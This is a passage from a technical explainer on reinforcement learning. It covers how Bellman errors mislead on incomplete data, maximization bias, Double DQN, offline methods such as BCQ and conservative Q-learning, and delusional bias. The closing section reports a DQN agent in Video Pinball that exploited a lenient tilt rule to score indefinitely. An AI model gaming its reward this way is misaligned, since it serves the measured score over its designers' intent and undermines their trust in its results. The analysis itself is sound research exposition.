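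Q(s₀) = C and Q(s₁) = C/γ

satisfy the equation on that step, because C − γ × C/γ = 0. With γ = 0.99, the learner could value s₀ at 100 and s₁ at about 101 without any Bellman error. The reverse is also possible. If Q(s₀) has its correct value of 0 and Q(s₁) is −C/γ, the Bellman error at s₀ is C although the estimate there is perfect.

In a complete episode, the value after the end is set to zero rather than estimated, which anchors the values before it. Here the data stop at s₁, and the only source for its value is the learner's own estimate. The problem arises whenever the target policy might go from a recorded state-action pair to one missing from the data. Infinitely many sets of values then satisfy every recorded equation, and more copies of the same records do not rule any of them out.

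*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives an example with rewards. The owner of an engine decides at each step whether to keep it or replace it. Keeping it pays 1 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, and replacing it costs 0.5. Under the target policy, the owner replaces the engine only at high mileage, but the data contain no such replacement. The survey sets the value of replacing at high mileage 10 too high and solves the other three Bellman equations exactly. The last column below repeats the calculation with that value 10 too low.

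| Mileage and action | In the data? | True value | Missing value 10 too high | Missing value 10 too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, keep | Yes | 5.34 | 13.53 | −2.84 |
| Low, replace | Yes | 4.31 | 11.67 | −3.05 |
| High, keep | Yes | 4.08 | 13.08 | −4.92 |
| High, replace | No | 4.31 | 14.31 | −5.69 |

The three recorded pairs have no Bellman error in either case, yet their values are wrong by 7.36 to 9.00. The error propagates backwards as a reward would. Keeping the engine at high mileage leads one step later to the missing replacement, whose value is off by 10, so with γ = 0.9 the value of keeping the engine is off by 0.9 × 10 = 9.

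### Robots and noisy data

Fujimoto and colleagues then tested whether this happens with neural networks and large datasets. The target policy for each robot was an expert that a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm had already trained. A noisy version of the expert collected the data. At noise level 0.1, it took a random action 10% of the time and added random disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its other actions. The noise level rose in steps to 0.5. Because of the disturbances, the data almost never contained the exact action the expert would have taken.

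The simulator and the expert are deterministic, so the double-sampling problem could not affect the results. The researchers measured the true values by running the expert from the recorded states and adding up its rewards. The table shows the results at noise level 0.5. The Bellman errors are mean squares and the value errors are fractions of the expert's average true value, so the two kinds of error can't be compared with each other.

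| Robot | Residual minimization: Bellman error | Residual minimization: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 0.63 | 169.78 | 0.22 |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35.38 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343.37 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On Humanoid, fitted Q-evaluation had almost 7,000 times the Bellman error of residual minimization but less than a sixth of its value error. It also had the lower value error at all the other noise levels on every robot.

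Residual minimization could do the task when it trained on data from the expert, with a value error of at most 0.16 on any robot. On Humanoid, switching from the expert's data to the noisiest data lowered its Bellman error from 1.11 to 0.07 but raised its value error from 0.06 to 0.63. Someone looking only at the Bellman error would have concluded that the noisy data gave better estimates.

The estimates from residual minimization were usually closer to the value of the noisy policy than to that of the expert, and they tended towards zero. For a weaker target policy, the method gave about the same values as for the expert on the noisiest datasets, so its estimates there hardly depended on the policy being evaluated. One would expect this if the network can assign any values to the missing actions.

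### Why fixed targets did better

Both methods need a value for the expert's action in the next state, which the data don't contain. Residual minimization can change that value to match the current prediction. Fitted Q-evaluation takes it from a frozen copy of the network, so the value depends on what the network has learned about similar states and actions. If the network generalizes well, the target is roughly right, and fitting the prediction to it incorporates information about the observed reward.

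Fujimoto and colleagues give a condition for this to work when each round of training fits its targets exactly. The largest value error on the data shrinks if γ times the largest expected error in the next values is smaller than the current largest error on the data. For example, if the current largest error is 10 and γ is 0.99, the error shrinks as long as the largest expected error in the next values is below about 10.1. The next values can therefore be inaccurate, but not much more so than the estimates for recorded actions. This means good generalization matters during training, when the network's features are still poor, and not only afterwards, as in supervised learning. The researchers suggest this is one reason reinforcement learning is so sensitive to its settings.

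The loss that fitted Q-evaluation minimizes is no better than the Bellman error as a measure of accuracy. Across trained networks, the two correlated about equally with the value error. Fitted Q-evaluation's advantage comes from repeatedly fitting new targets.

That advantage can disappear when the data cover very little of the environment. The economics survey repeated the comparison in a model of a growing economy, using data on only 11 of 4,795 possible state-action pairs. Residual minimization reached a Bellman error about 1,500 times lower than fitted Q-evaluation, but their average value errors were nearly equal, at 7.38 and 7.31. The highest-valued actions under either network were optimal in only 6% to 8% of states. The survey measured value error over all 4,795 pairs, whereas Fujimoto and colleagues measured it on data that resembled the training data. The two results are compatible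 because generalization can cover small gaps around recorded actions but can't make up for an almost empty dataset.

### When the Bellman error is still useful

Fujimoto and colleagues found the Bellman error usable as a training objective when the data come from the target policy itself. The value error is a discounted sum of Bellman errors along the target policy's path, so reducing those errors lowers the upper bound on the value error. Among networks trained by residual minimization, the correlation between the two errors on the expert's data ranged from 0.74 to 0.99. For fitted Q-evaluation, it was between 0.72 and 0.81 on four robots, but only 0.11 on Humanoid.

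Networks from the same method tend to have similar biases, so a smaller Bellman error usually means a smaller value error. Networks from different methods can have different biases, and then comparing their Bellman errors is not a reliable way to tell which is more accurate, as happened on HalfCheetah. On slightly noisy data, the correlation failed even within one method. At noise level 0.1, it was negative for residual minimization on all five robots, from −0.46 to −0.83, so networks with lower Bellman errors tended to be less accurate.

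This limits the practical value of the finding. A researcher who has complete episodes from the target policy can check the values directly, though noisily, by adding up the observed rewards. The Bellman error would be most useful when such episodes are unavailable, but it is least reliable then.

### Loops without discounting

If the discount factor γ is 1, wrong values can satisfy the Bellman equation even when the data are complete. Imagine three rooms in a circle, where each step leads to the next room and gives no reward. The equation requires only that all three rooms have the same value, so 5 and 1,000 satisfy it, as does the correct value, 0. With γ = 0.99, the only solution is 0, but setting every room's value to 100 still gives a Bellman error of only 1.

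If a policy is certain to reach a final state with a known reward, only the correct values satisfy its Bellman equation. This is why Watkins and Dayan's extension to γ = 1 requires that the agent eventually reach a final state.

When the agent can choose whether to leave, the optimality equation may still have many solutions. Suppose a room has two actions. Leaving pays 1 and ends the episode, while waiting pays nothing and leads back to the same room. With γ = 1, the equations are

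Q(leave) = 1

Q(wait) = max(Q(wait), 1)

Any value of 1 or more for waiting satisfies the second equation. The correct value is 1, since the agent can wait once and then leave. But an agent that values waiting at 5 has no Bellman error anywhere, and it waits forever without collecting the reward. A small penalty for waiting removes the wrong solutions. If the penalty is 0.1 per wait, the second equation becomes Q(wait) = max(Q(wait), 1) − 0.1, and its only solution is 0.9.

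### States that look alike

So far we have assumed that the learner can measure its Bellman error. Sutton and Barto show in their textbook that this may be impossible when different states look the same to the learner, no matter how much data it has.

They compare two environments without choices. In the first, the screen is either red or blue. Red always leads to blue with a reward of 0. Blue either leads to red with a reward of 1 or stays blue with a reward of −1, with equal probability. The second environment has two blue states that look identical. Red leads to either of them with equal probability. The first blue state always leads to red with a reward of 1. The second blue state always gives a reward of −1 and leads to either blue state with equal probability.

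In both environments, an observer sees one red screen, then a run of blue screens that each give a reward of −1 except the last, which gives 1. The run lengths also have the same probabilities, so no test on the data can distinguish the environments.

Now suppose the learner assigns every screen a value of 0. In the first environment, the average reward from blue is 0, so the Bellman error is 0 everywhere. In the second, one blue state always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives −1, so each has a Bellman error of size 1. The agent spends a third of its time in each of the three states, so the mean squared Bellman error is 2/3. The Bellman error therefore differs between the two environments even though the data and the values are the same.

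The values that minimize the error also differ. In the first environment they are 0 for both colors. In the second, as γ approaches 1, they approach −1/2 for red and 0 for blue. A learner that sees only colors can't know which values to aim for. In the earlier coin-toss example, a second sample from the same state would have corrected the bias, but here the learner can't tell when it is in the same state.

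*Generalizing the Projected Bellman Error Objective for Nonlinear Value Estimation* attributes the counterexample to this partial observability and proposes a version of the error that can be learned from data. This version trains a second function to predict the average temporal-difference error. If the function's only input is the screen's color, it predicts 0 for blue in both environments, and the measured error is the same in both. The objective is therefore learnable, but a single value for blue still can't be right for both blue states.

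### Wrong values and wrong actions

Wrong values can still lead to the right actions. An agent that acts greedily takes the action with the largest value in its current state, so only the order of the values matters. Adding 100 to every value leaves its behavior unchanged. The added amount can vary from state to state, as long as it is the same for all actions within a state.

In the engine example, when the missing value is 10 too high, every estimate is wrong by more than 7, but the owner still makes the right choice at both mileages. When the missing value is 10 too low, keeping the engine at high mileage looks better than replacing it, at −4.92 against −5.69. An owner who follows these values never replaces the engine, and from high mileage earns 0.2 per step forever, a return of 2 instead of 4.31. The true values of the two actions are so close that setting the missing value only 2.4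 too low would cause the same mistake. The estimates for 10 too high and 10 too low both satisfy all three recorded equations exactly, so we can't tell from the Bellman error on the data which set leads to the right decision.

A standard bound limits the damage. Suppose no estimate of Q∗ is wrong by more than e. The greedy action can then be worse than the best one by at most 2e, which happens when the estimate for the chosen action is e too high and the estimate for the best action is e too low. The agent may make a mistake of this size at every step, so its total loss is at most

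2e + γ(2e) + γ²(2e) + … = 2e/(1 − γ)

The bound is tight. For example, a problem might have a single state and two actions that both lead back to it, one with a reward of 0 and the other with a reward of −2e. Their optimal values are 0 and −2e. If the agent estimates both at −e, each estimate is off by e, but the actions are tied and the agent may choose the worse one forever.

At γ = 0.99, the loss in return can be up to 200 times the largest value error. DQN's clipped rewards keep every return between −100 and 100, so no policy can be more than 200 worse than another. The bound is therefore informative only if every value estimate is off by less than 1.

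*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025), a survey of the theory of learning from a fixed dataset, also bounds the loss directly by the Bellman error. The bound is the sum of two averages, divided by 1 − γ. The first is the average amount by which the right-hand side of the optimality equation exceeds the estimate along the path of the best policy. The second is the average amount by which the estimate exceeds the right-hand side along the path of the greedy policy. If every value is too high by the same constant, the two averages cancel and the bound is 0, which is correct because the error doesn't change which actions the greedy policy takes.

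This bound depends only on the Bellman errors in the states that the best policy and the agent's own greedy policy would visit. Lee and Yang describe earlier experiments consistent with this, in which the Bellman error was a poor guide to a policy's quality unless the data came from the states an optimal policy would visit.

### What restores the guarantees

Theorists have proved that learning from a fixed dataset can work under two main conditions, one on the data and the other on the set of functions the learner can represent.

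The condition on the data is *coverage*. For each state-action pair, we divide its share of the target policy's visits, with later visits discounted, by its share of the data. A pair that makes up 10% of the visits but 1% of the data has a ratio of 10. Coverage means that the largest ratio, C, is finite. In the two-state example, C is infinite because the target policy visits s₁, which never appears in the data.

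A weaker form of coverage is enough if the learner generalizes in a known way. Jiang and Xie explain that when estimates are weighted sums of fixed features, the data need to cover only the combinations of features that the target policy encounters. A state can then be missing from the data without harming the estimates if its features are common in other states. Something similar may explain why fitted Q-evaluation worked on the robots despite missing actions, though the theorem does not apply to neural networks whose features change during training.

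The condition on the functions is *Bellman completeness*. If the learner can represent a set of values, it must also be able to represent the values that result from applying the Bellman operation T to them. Being able to represent the true values is not enough. In the earlier example of divergence, two states with a shared weight had the values w and 2w, and a weight of 0 gave the correct values. But if the second state leads back to itself and γ is 0.9, applying T gives both states a value of 1.8w. The learner can't represent two equal nonzero values, so each round of fitting introduces a new error. Jiang and Xie note that fitted Q-evaluation can diverge in such a case even with infinite data and perfect fitting.

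A larger network does not necessarily solve this. Suppose all rewards are 0 and the learner can represent only the value 0 for both states. This set is complete, since applying T to zeros gives zeros. If the learner can also represent the values 1 and 2, the set is no longer complete, because T turns them into 1.8 and 1.8, which the learner cannot represent. Adding that pair requires adding 1.62 and 1.62, and so on. In supervised learning, a richer set of functions never worsens the best available fit, but here it can break the condition the guarantee depends on. A full table is always complete because it can store any value for each state.

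With coverage and completeness, Jiang and Xie show that a version of residual minimization that corrects for randomness estimates the target policy's return with an error of at most about

V_max/(1 − γ) × √(C log(N/δ)/n)

where V_max is the largest possible return, N the number of functions the learner chooses from, δ the accepted probability of failure and n the number of recorded steps. Halving the error takes four times as much data. A policy with twice the ratio C needs twice as much data for the same accuracy.

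The correction for randomness trains a second function to predict the target, so that the learner can subtract the variance from its loss. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) accepts Fujimoto and colleagues' criticism of the squared Bellman error and avoids squaring. It multiplies the temporal-difference error by test functions, called critics, and looks for values that make the average of each product zero. These averages need only one observed next state per step. The set of critics has to be rich enough to reveal violations of the equation but simple enough to compute with. This method also needs coverage, because no critic can reveal a violation on steps that never occur in the data.

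*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for fitted Q-iteration, an idealized version of DQN that fits a new set of targets in each round. The loss from following the final greedy policy is at most 2γC/(1 − γ)² times the largest typical fitting error of any round, plus a term that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. Here C is a stricter measure of coverage that accounts for every sequence of policies the agent might follow. Even with perfect coverage, where C is 1, the multiplier at γ = 0.99 is 19,800.

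For neural networks, the fitting error can fall very slowly as the data grow. In one of Jiao and colleagues' theorems, with ten input dimensions and targets of bounded steepness, halving the bound on the loss takes about 67 million times as much data. Special structure in the inputs can improve this rate, and actual losses may be far below the bound. The theorem also assumes that every round uses a fresh batch of data and that training finds the best possible fit. DQN meets neither assumption, because it reuses its replay memory and replaces its targets before it has finished fitting them.

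Coverage is also harder to achieve when the agent is learning a policy instead of evaluating a given one. The data then have to cover the best policy and the policy the agent ends up with, which nobody knows in advance. The usual solution is to assume that the data cover every policy the agent could choose, but such coverage may be impossible in practice. If an agent chooses among 18 actions five times in a row, and each choice leads to a different state, there are about 1.9 million paths. The ratio C is then at least that large for some policy, however one collects the data. Pessimistic methods, which assign low values where the data are thin, need the data to cover only one good policy.

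## Can the agent exploit mistakes in its own value estimates?

The robot experiments in the previous section evaluated a fixed policy, so errors in the estimates could not change its actions. DQN instead chooses actions by their estimated values, and each update's target uses the largest of those values. An action can have the largest estimate because it is the best or because its estimate is too high. Taking the maximum therefore favors actions with inflated estimates, even though nothing in the program searches for errors.

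### How a maximum turns noise into optimism

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average. But the larger of the two is −1 only if both are too low, which happens one time in four. Otherwise it is 1, so its average is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

The bias grows with the number of actions. If ten actions are each worth 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the largest estimate averages about 1.54. With 18 actions, the most in any Atari game, it averages about 1.82.

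The update then passes the bias back to earlier states. Consider a long corridor in which every state has ten actions, all of which lead to the next state and earn no reward, so every true value is 0. The largest estimate in the last state averages 1.54, so with γ = 0.99 the targets one state earlier average 0.99 × 1.54 = 1.52. The estimates fitted to those targets have their own errors, so the largest averages 1.52 + 1.54 = 3.06. The average is 4.57 one state further back and approaches 1.54/(1 − 0.99) = 154 far from the end. This is an extreme case because real errors are neither independent nor equally large everywhere.

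A table eventually loses this bias, because the falling learning rates in Watkins and Dayan's theorem average the noise away. A network may always have some error left. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this as a main reason why Q-learning so often failed with neural networks. They showed that if n actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the largest estimate is too high by an average of

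ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

The bias is smaller when one action is clearly better than the rest, and it disappears when the error ranges of the two best actions don't overlap. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more trouble in navigation than in board games, because navigation more often has many moves that are about equally good. They also calculated how accurate a network must be if the only reward is 1 at the goal. Under their worst-case assumptions, an agent with five actions can learn a 60-step route only if ε is below about 0.0094. In their experiments with a simulated robot, one kind of network often produced values 10 or more above their targets, even though no return could exceed 1.

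Overestimation does harm only when it raises some values more than others, as it usually does. Suppose an agent can go to a room with one familiar action worth 0.5, or to a room with the ten uncertain actions, each worth 0. On average, the agent values the second room at 1.54, more than the first, because it knows less about the actions there.

### Double DQN

The bias arises because the agent uses the same estimates to select an action and to evaluate it. In 2010, Hado van Hasselt proposed *Double Q-learning*, which trains two tables on different experience and uses one to select the action and the other to estimate its value. In the example with ten actions, an error that makes an action look best in one table is independent of that action's error in the other, so the second table's estimate for it averages 0, the correct value.

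van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, adapted the idea to DQN without adding a network. DQN already has two sets of weights, the current θ and the target network's θ⁻. Their agent, Double DQN, uses the target

y = r + γQ(s′, a∗; θ⁻), where a∗ is the action with the largest Q(s′,a; θ)

In the earlier Pong example, the target network valued "stay", "up" and "down" on the next screen at 0.70, 0.80 and −0.90. DQN uses the highest value, 0.80, which gives a target of 0.792. Suppose the current network instead gives "stay" the highest value by a small margin. Double DQN then uses the target network's value for "stay", 0.70, which gives a target of 0.693. If both networks give the same action the highest value, the two methods produce the same target. With the same target network, Double DQN's target can never be higher than DQN's.

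To measure the bias, van Hasselt and colleagues compared each network's average prediction with the discounted return its best policy earned. DQN's predictions were too high in all 49 games, by varying amounts. On Asterix and Wizard of Wor they became extremely high, and scores fell as the predictions rose. Double DQN's predictions were much closer to the real returns, and it learned steadily on both games. The researchers conclude that overestimation caused the instability in these two games, rather than the general problem of combining off-policy data with a network. The two explanations overlap, since inflated values also spread through bootstrapping and shared weights.

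With DQN's settings unchanged, the median score across the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7% of the human benchmark, and the mean from 241.1% to 330.3%. When games started from positions a human expert had reached, the median rose from 47.5% to 88.4%. The gains were uneven. Road Runner rose from 233% to 617%, but Centipede fell from 63% to 21%. In Pong, DQN played almost perfectly despite slight overestimation.

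The target network is an older copy of the current one, so the two tend to make the same mistakes. Immediately after each copy, they are identical and Double DQN is the same as DQN. van Hasselt and colleagues reduced this problem in a tuned version of Double DQN by tripling the interval between copies. Even so, *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) reports that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 games, all except Montezuma's Revenge.

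One proposed agent trains two sets of action values, and each set evaluates the actions that the other selects. The two share every layer except the last and train on different minibatches. The agent overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of 57 games and performed better over the course of training in 47. It also makes half as many updates as Double DQN, which might by itself slow the growth of errors. But when the number of updates was doubled in a test on 11 games, the agent still overestimated less.

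Removing more of the bias did not always help. With two completely separate networks, the estimates were often too low, and the improvement over Double DQN fell from 31% to 23%. Also giving each network its own replay memory lowered the estimates further and made the agent play substantially worse. With separate memories, each network learns from less data, and the loss of accuracy can outweigh the reduction in bias.

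### Actions that the data do not contain

An agent that acts in the environment can discover some of its mistakes. Suppose one action ends the episode with a reward of 1, and another, which the agent has never tried, ends it with 0. The network estimates that the untried action is worth 3. The agent tries it, receives 0, and with a learning rate of 0.5 lowers the estimate to 1.5. After a second try the estimate is 0.75, so the agent switches to the better action.

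If the agent learns from a fixed dataset that contains only the first action, the estimate stays at 3. With γ = 0.9, the step before then gets a target of 2.7 instead of 0.9. As the engine example showed, many sets of values can fit incomplete data equally well. A policy that maximizes the estimated values will favor the actions whose values the network overestimates.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call such mistakes *extrapolation error*. They tested DDPG, a relative of DQN for continuous actions such as the forces of a robot's motors. Because it can't compare infinitely many actions one by one, DDPG trains a second network to output the action with the highest estimated value. The researchers first let one DDPG agent control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and then trained another on the recorded data without letting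 it act. They used three datasets:

- *Final buffer.* All the experience from a million steps of training, with a lot of random noise in the actions so that the data would be varied.
- *Concurrent.* The same experience, in the same replay memory, that the acting agent was learning from at the time.
- *Imitation.* A million steps by an agent that had already learned the task.

The agent that could not act did much worse than the acting agent on all three datasets, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. The concurrent test is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, yet their performance differed greatly in every trial. The data contained the results of the acting agent's mistakes, but the other agent made mistakes about different actions, and the data did not contain the results of those. On the expert data, the agent that could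 not act quickly came to prefer actions the expert had never taken and failed to learn the task.

Acting corrects overestimates better than underestimates. If an untried action is worth 2 but the network puts it at 0, the agent will keep choosing an action worth 1 and will find the better one only by exploring. DQN still overestimated in every game while it was playing, so acting doesn't remove all overestimation. van Hasselt and colleagues distinguish this overestimation from deliberate optimism, in which an algorithm adds a bonus to actions it knows little about. Taking the maximum can also inflate the values of actions the agent has tried many times and has little left to learn about.

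One can estimate a new policy's return from recorded episodes by weighting each episode by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it than the recorded policy was. This estimate is unbiased and needs no value function, but Jiang and Xie point out that the data it requires can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. If the recorded policy chose between two actions by coin toss at each of 20 steps and the new policy never acts randomly, only about one recorded episode in a million follows the new policy at every step.

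Fujimoto and colleagues restrict the choice of actions instead. When values are stored in a table, their method takes the maximum only over actions that the data contain for that state. In a deterministic environment, if every recorded next state has recorded actions or ends the episode, this finds the best policy that uses only recorded steps, which is at least as good as the policy that collected the data. The version for continuous actions, BCQ, trains a network to propose actions similar to those in the data, adjusts them slightly, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Of the methods tested, only BCQ matched or beat the data-collecting policy on every task. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same problem on Atari. When the data came from a single policy, existing algorithms did worse than that policy and worse than a DQN that could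 play the games while it learned, while a version of BCQ for discrete actions did best.

### Lowering the values of untried actions

An algorithm can also lower its value estimates for unfamiliar actions instead of forbidding them. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) adds a penalty to the usual squared error. The penalty is a weight α times the difference between the mean value of the actions the policy would choose and the mean value of the actions in the data. Minimizing it lowers the estimated values of the actions the policy favors and raises those of the recorded actions.

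In a table, the penalty changes each value from its target y to

y − α(π/β − 1)

where π is the probability that the policy chooses the action and β is the action's share of the data in that state. Suppose α is 0.1, and the policy chooses an action 90% of the time that makes up only 10% of the data. The ratio is 9, so the value falls by 0.8. The state's other action has a ratio of 1/9, and its value rises by about 0.09. If the policy chose actions in the same proportions as the data, the penalty would change nothing.

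Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy is very likely to be no higher than its true value in every recorded state. Individual action values can still be too high. The more data there are, the smaller α can be. For simplicity, the proof assumes that every action appears in the data at least occasionally. If an action never appears, β is 0 and the formula breaks down, because no recorded result limits how far the action's value can fall.

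A common version of the penalty replaces the policy's average with a smooth approximation to the maximum. It pushes down hardest on the actions with the highest current values, and the push weakens as those values fall. The Bellman error counteracts the penalty only for actions in the data, by pulling their values back towards the target. The method can therefore lower inflated estimates for untried actions without ruining the values supported by the data.

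Kumar and colleagues report that the method often achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods, especially on data from a mixture of policies. Its main drawback is excessive caution. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the method tends to underestimate values too much, so it may reject a good action merely because the data contain few examples of it.

### Judging a policy by its lowest consistent value

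Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply pessimism to whole value functions rather than to separate actions. They start with a set of candidate policies and a set of candidate value functions, and proceed in three steps:

1. For each policy, estimate the Bellman error of every value function on the data, and keep the functions whose error is below a threshold.
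2. Score the policy by the lowest value that any remaining function gives it in the starting state.
3. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The estimate in the first step subtracts the error that even the best-fitting function would have, so random outcomes don't count against a function.

The engine example, in which the data contain no replacement at high mileage, illustrates the method. Rewards there lie between −0.5 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 every return lies between −5 and 10. If the candidate functions include every table of values in that range, and the data are plentiful for the other three choices, the results for an owner who starts at low mileage are:

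| Policy | True return | Lowest consistent value | Highest consistent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep | 3.45 | 3.45 | 3.45 |
| Replace at high mileage | 5.34 | −2.27 | 10 |

The method wrongly chooses to keep the engine forever. But the data would be the same if replacing at high mileage led to a loss of 0.5 at every step from then on, and keeping the engine would then be right. Once the data include enough replacements at high mileage, the only consistent value for the second policy is 5.34, and the method chooses that policy.

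The guarantee follows from a short argument. Let J(π) be the true return of policy π and L(π) its lowest consistent value. If the true value function passes the test for every policy, then L(π) is never above J(π). The chosen policy π̂ has the highest L, so for any other policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π)

The chosen policy is therefore worse than π by at most J(π) − L(π). This gap depends on how well the data determine the value of π, not on how well they cover the rejected policies. In the example, the gap is 0 for the policy of always keeping, so the chosen policy is at least as good as that policy.

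With n recorded steps, Xie and colleagues bound the shortfall against any well-covered policy by a constant times

V_max√C/(1 − γ) × √(log(NM/δ)/n)

where N is the number of value functions, M the number of policies, δ the accepted chance of failure and V_max the largest possible return. C measures how much larger a function's squared Bellman error can be along the policy's path than on the data. It can be small even if the policy visits unrecorded states, provided that every function with a large error there also has a large error on the data. For poorly covered policies, the bound has a further term that grows with the disagreement among the remaining functions.

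The theorem assumes that the candidate functions include a good approximation to the true values of every candidate policy. It also assumes independent samples and at least approximate Bellman completeness. The threshold depends on how good the approximation is, which a learner usually doesn't know. Checking every function for every policy would also take far too long, so Xie and colleagues give a practical version that turns the consistency test into a penalty and has a somewhat weaker guarantee.

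Later theory still relies on similar assumptions. In Jiang and Xie's 2025 survey, the guarantees depend on the assumptions made about the functions and the data. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses Bellman-consistent pessimism in the theory behind an agent that learns from people's preferences between recorded episodes. Its practical algorithm trains several value functions rather than searching the set of consistent ones, and it lowers the discount factor where they disagree most, so uncertain future rewards count for less. As of 2026, the exact method is thus more useful for proofs than in practice.

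### Values that no available policy can earn

Even without noise or missing data, the maximum in the Bellman target can produce values that the agent cannot achieve. Each update picks the best action in the next state separately, but a network with limited capacity may be unable to prefer all of those actions at once. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018), in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, call this *delusional bias*.

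Their simplest example has four states in a row and no discounting. Action 2 moves the agent to the next state, except in state 4, where it gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. Action 1 ends the episode with no reward, except in state 1, where it gives a reward of 0.3 and has a 10% chance of leading to state 4 instead of ending the episode. With a table of values, the agent would learn to take action 2 in every state, for a total reward of 2.

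Instead, the agent has only two weights, w and v, and computes its values as follows:

| State | Value of action 1 | Value of action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | v | 0.8w |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8w |
| 3 | 0 | −w |
| 4 | v | −w |

The agent prefers action 2 in state 2 only if w is positive, and in state 3 only if w is negative, so no choice of weights lets it walk the whole row. The best policy available to it takes action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 4, for an average of 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. The weights w = −2 and v = 0.5 produce this policy.

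Q-learning doesn't find the policy worth 0.5. When w is negative, state 3 looks valuable, so the update raises the value of moving there from state 2. It does this by raising w, which lowers the value of state 3. These opposing updates settle at about w = −0.235 and v = 0.279. In state 4, action 1 then looks slightly better than action 2, so the agent gives up the reward of 2 and earns only 0.3. If the algorithm skips the updates that rely on incompatible choices, it reaches the policy worth 0.5.

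The remedy keeps several values for each action, along with the choices in other states that each value depends on. During updates, the algorithm discards any combination of choices that no single setting of the weights can produce. Lu and colleagues prove that in small environments this finds the best policy the approximation can represent. They tested it on a 4 × 4 grid with four random features per state and action. The usual methods ended with policies worth 0 in nine of ten runs, while the new methods came close to the best possible return.

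Tracking all these combinations is impractical in a large environment, and for deep networks even checking whether one set of choices is possible is computationally hard. *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) uses an approximation that penalizes incompatible targets and keeps several networks with different commitments. It reports improvements, some dramatic, on a variety of Atari games. This suggests that delusional bias matters in practice, though the penalty and the search over several networks could also help for other reasons.

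### What an optimal action value leaves out

Exact values can also be misleading, because Q∗(s,a) is the return from taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards, even if the agent comes straight back to s. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2016) argue in *Increasing the Action Gap* that, for a poor action, this number describes a policy that takes the action on the first visit to s and a better one on the next.

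In the earlier room example, leaving gives a reward of 1 and waiting gives 0. If γ is now 0.99, the optimal value of leaving is 1 and the optimal value of waiting is 0.99, because the agent can wait once and then leave. But a greedy agent makes the same choice every time it sees the same state, so if its estimate for waiting is just over 0.01 too high, it waits forever and gets no reward.

In an example from Bellemare and colleagues, an agent has an endless supply of cake. Eating a piece gives a reward of 1 but leads half the time to a permanently bad state. Eating once is worth −0.1, abstaining is worth 0, and eating at every opportunity is worth about −0.2 with γ = 0.99. An agent with exact values never eats, but errors in its estimates can lead it to eat repeatedly, because the gap between the two actions' values reflects only the loss from eating once.

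The *consistent Bellman operator* widens the margin by changing the update for actions that lead back to the same state. For these actions, it uses the value of the same action instead of the maximum over all actions. The equation for waiting becomes Q(wait) = 0.99 × Q(wait), so the value of waiting is 0 and the margin grows from 0.01 to 1.

Game screens rarely repeat exactly, so for Atari, Bellemare and colleagues used a related rule called advantage learning. It subtracts from each target a fixed fraction of the gap between the state's best value and the value of the action taken. They prove that when values are stored in a table and the fraction is below 1, any rule that subtracts no more than this preserves the values of the best actions and keeps the values of worse actions below them. The values of worse actions no longer need to satisfy the Bellman equation.

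They trained DQN with this change on 60 Atari games, after tuning the fraction on five of them. The modified DQN scored significantly higher than ordinary DQN on 37 games and significantly lower on one. On Space Invaders, the only game for which they compared the estimates in detail, the predicted values were lower and more realistic, with larger gaps between actions. They suggest that the larger gaps also reduce overestimation, which fits Thrun and Schwartz's result that the bias is greatest when several actions have nearly equal values.

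## Does the equation train the behaviour its designers meant?

Training on the Bellman equation can fail in two ways. The learned values may be wrong for the given rewards, for example because the maximum favors overestimated actions, or they may be right for rewards that don't reflect what the designers wanted. A Bellman error of zero at every state and action rules out only the first failure, because the rewards are an input to the equation. If a programmer swapped the rewards for winning and losing a point in Pong, the equation would still have exactly one solution, and an agent that acted on it would lose points as quickly as possible.

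Video Pinball, where DQN scored many times as much as the human tester, is a real-game example of the second problem. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, trained a DQN on it with an open-source version of the 2015 program and examined how it scored. The agent ignored the flippers, which stop the ball from falling out at the bottom, and steered the ball entirely by nudging the table. A real machine "tilts" and ends the turn after a few strong shoves, but the Atari version's tilt rule is lenient, and the agent learned to stay just within it. It first nudged the ball through a pipe at the top right four times, which earned an extra ball. It then moved the ball to a pipe on the left and bounced it through indefinitely, scoring each time.

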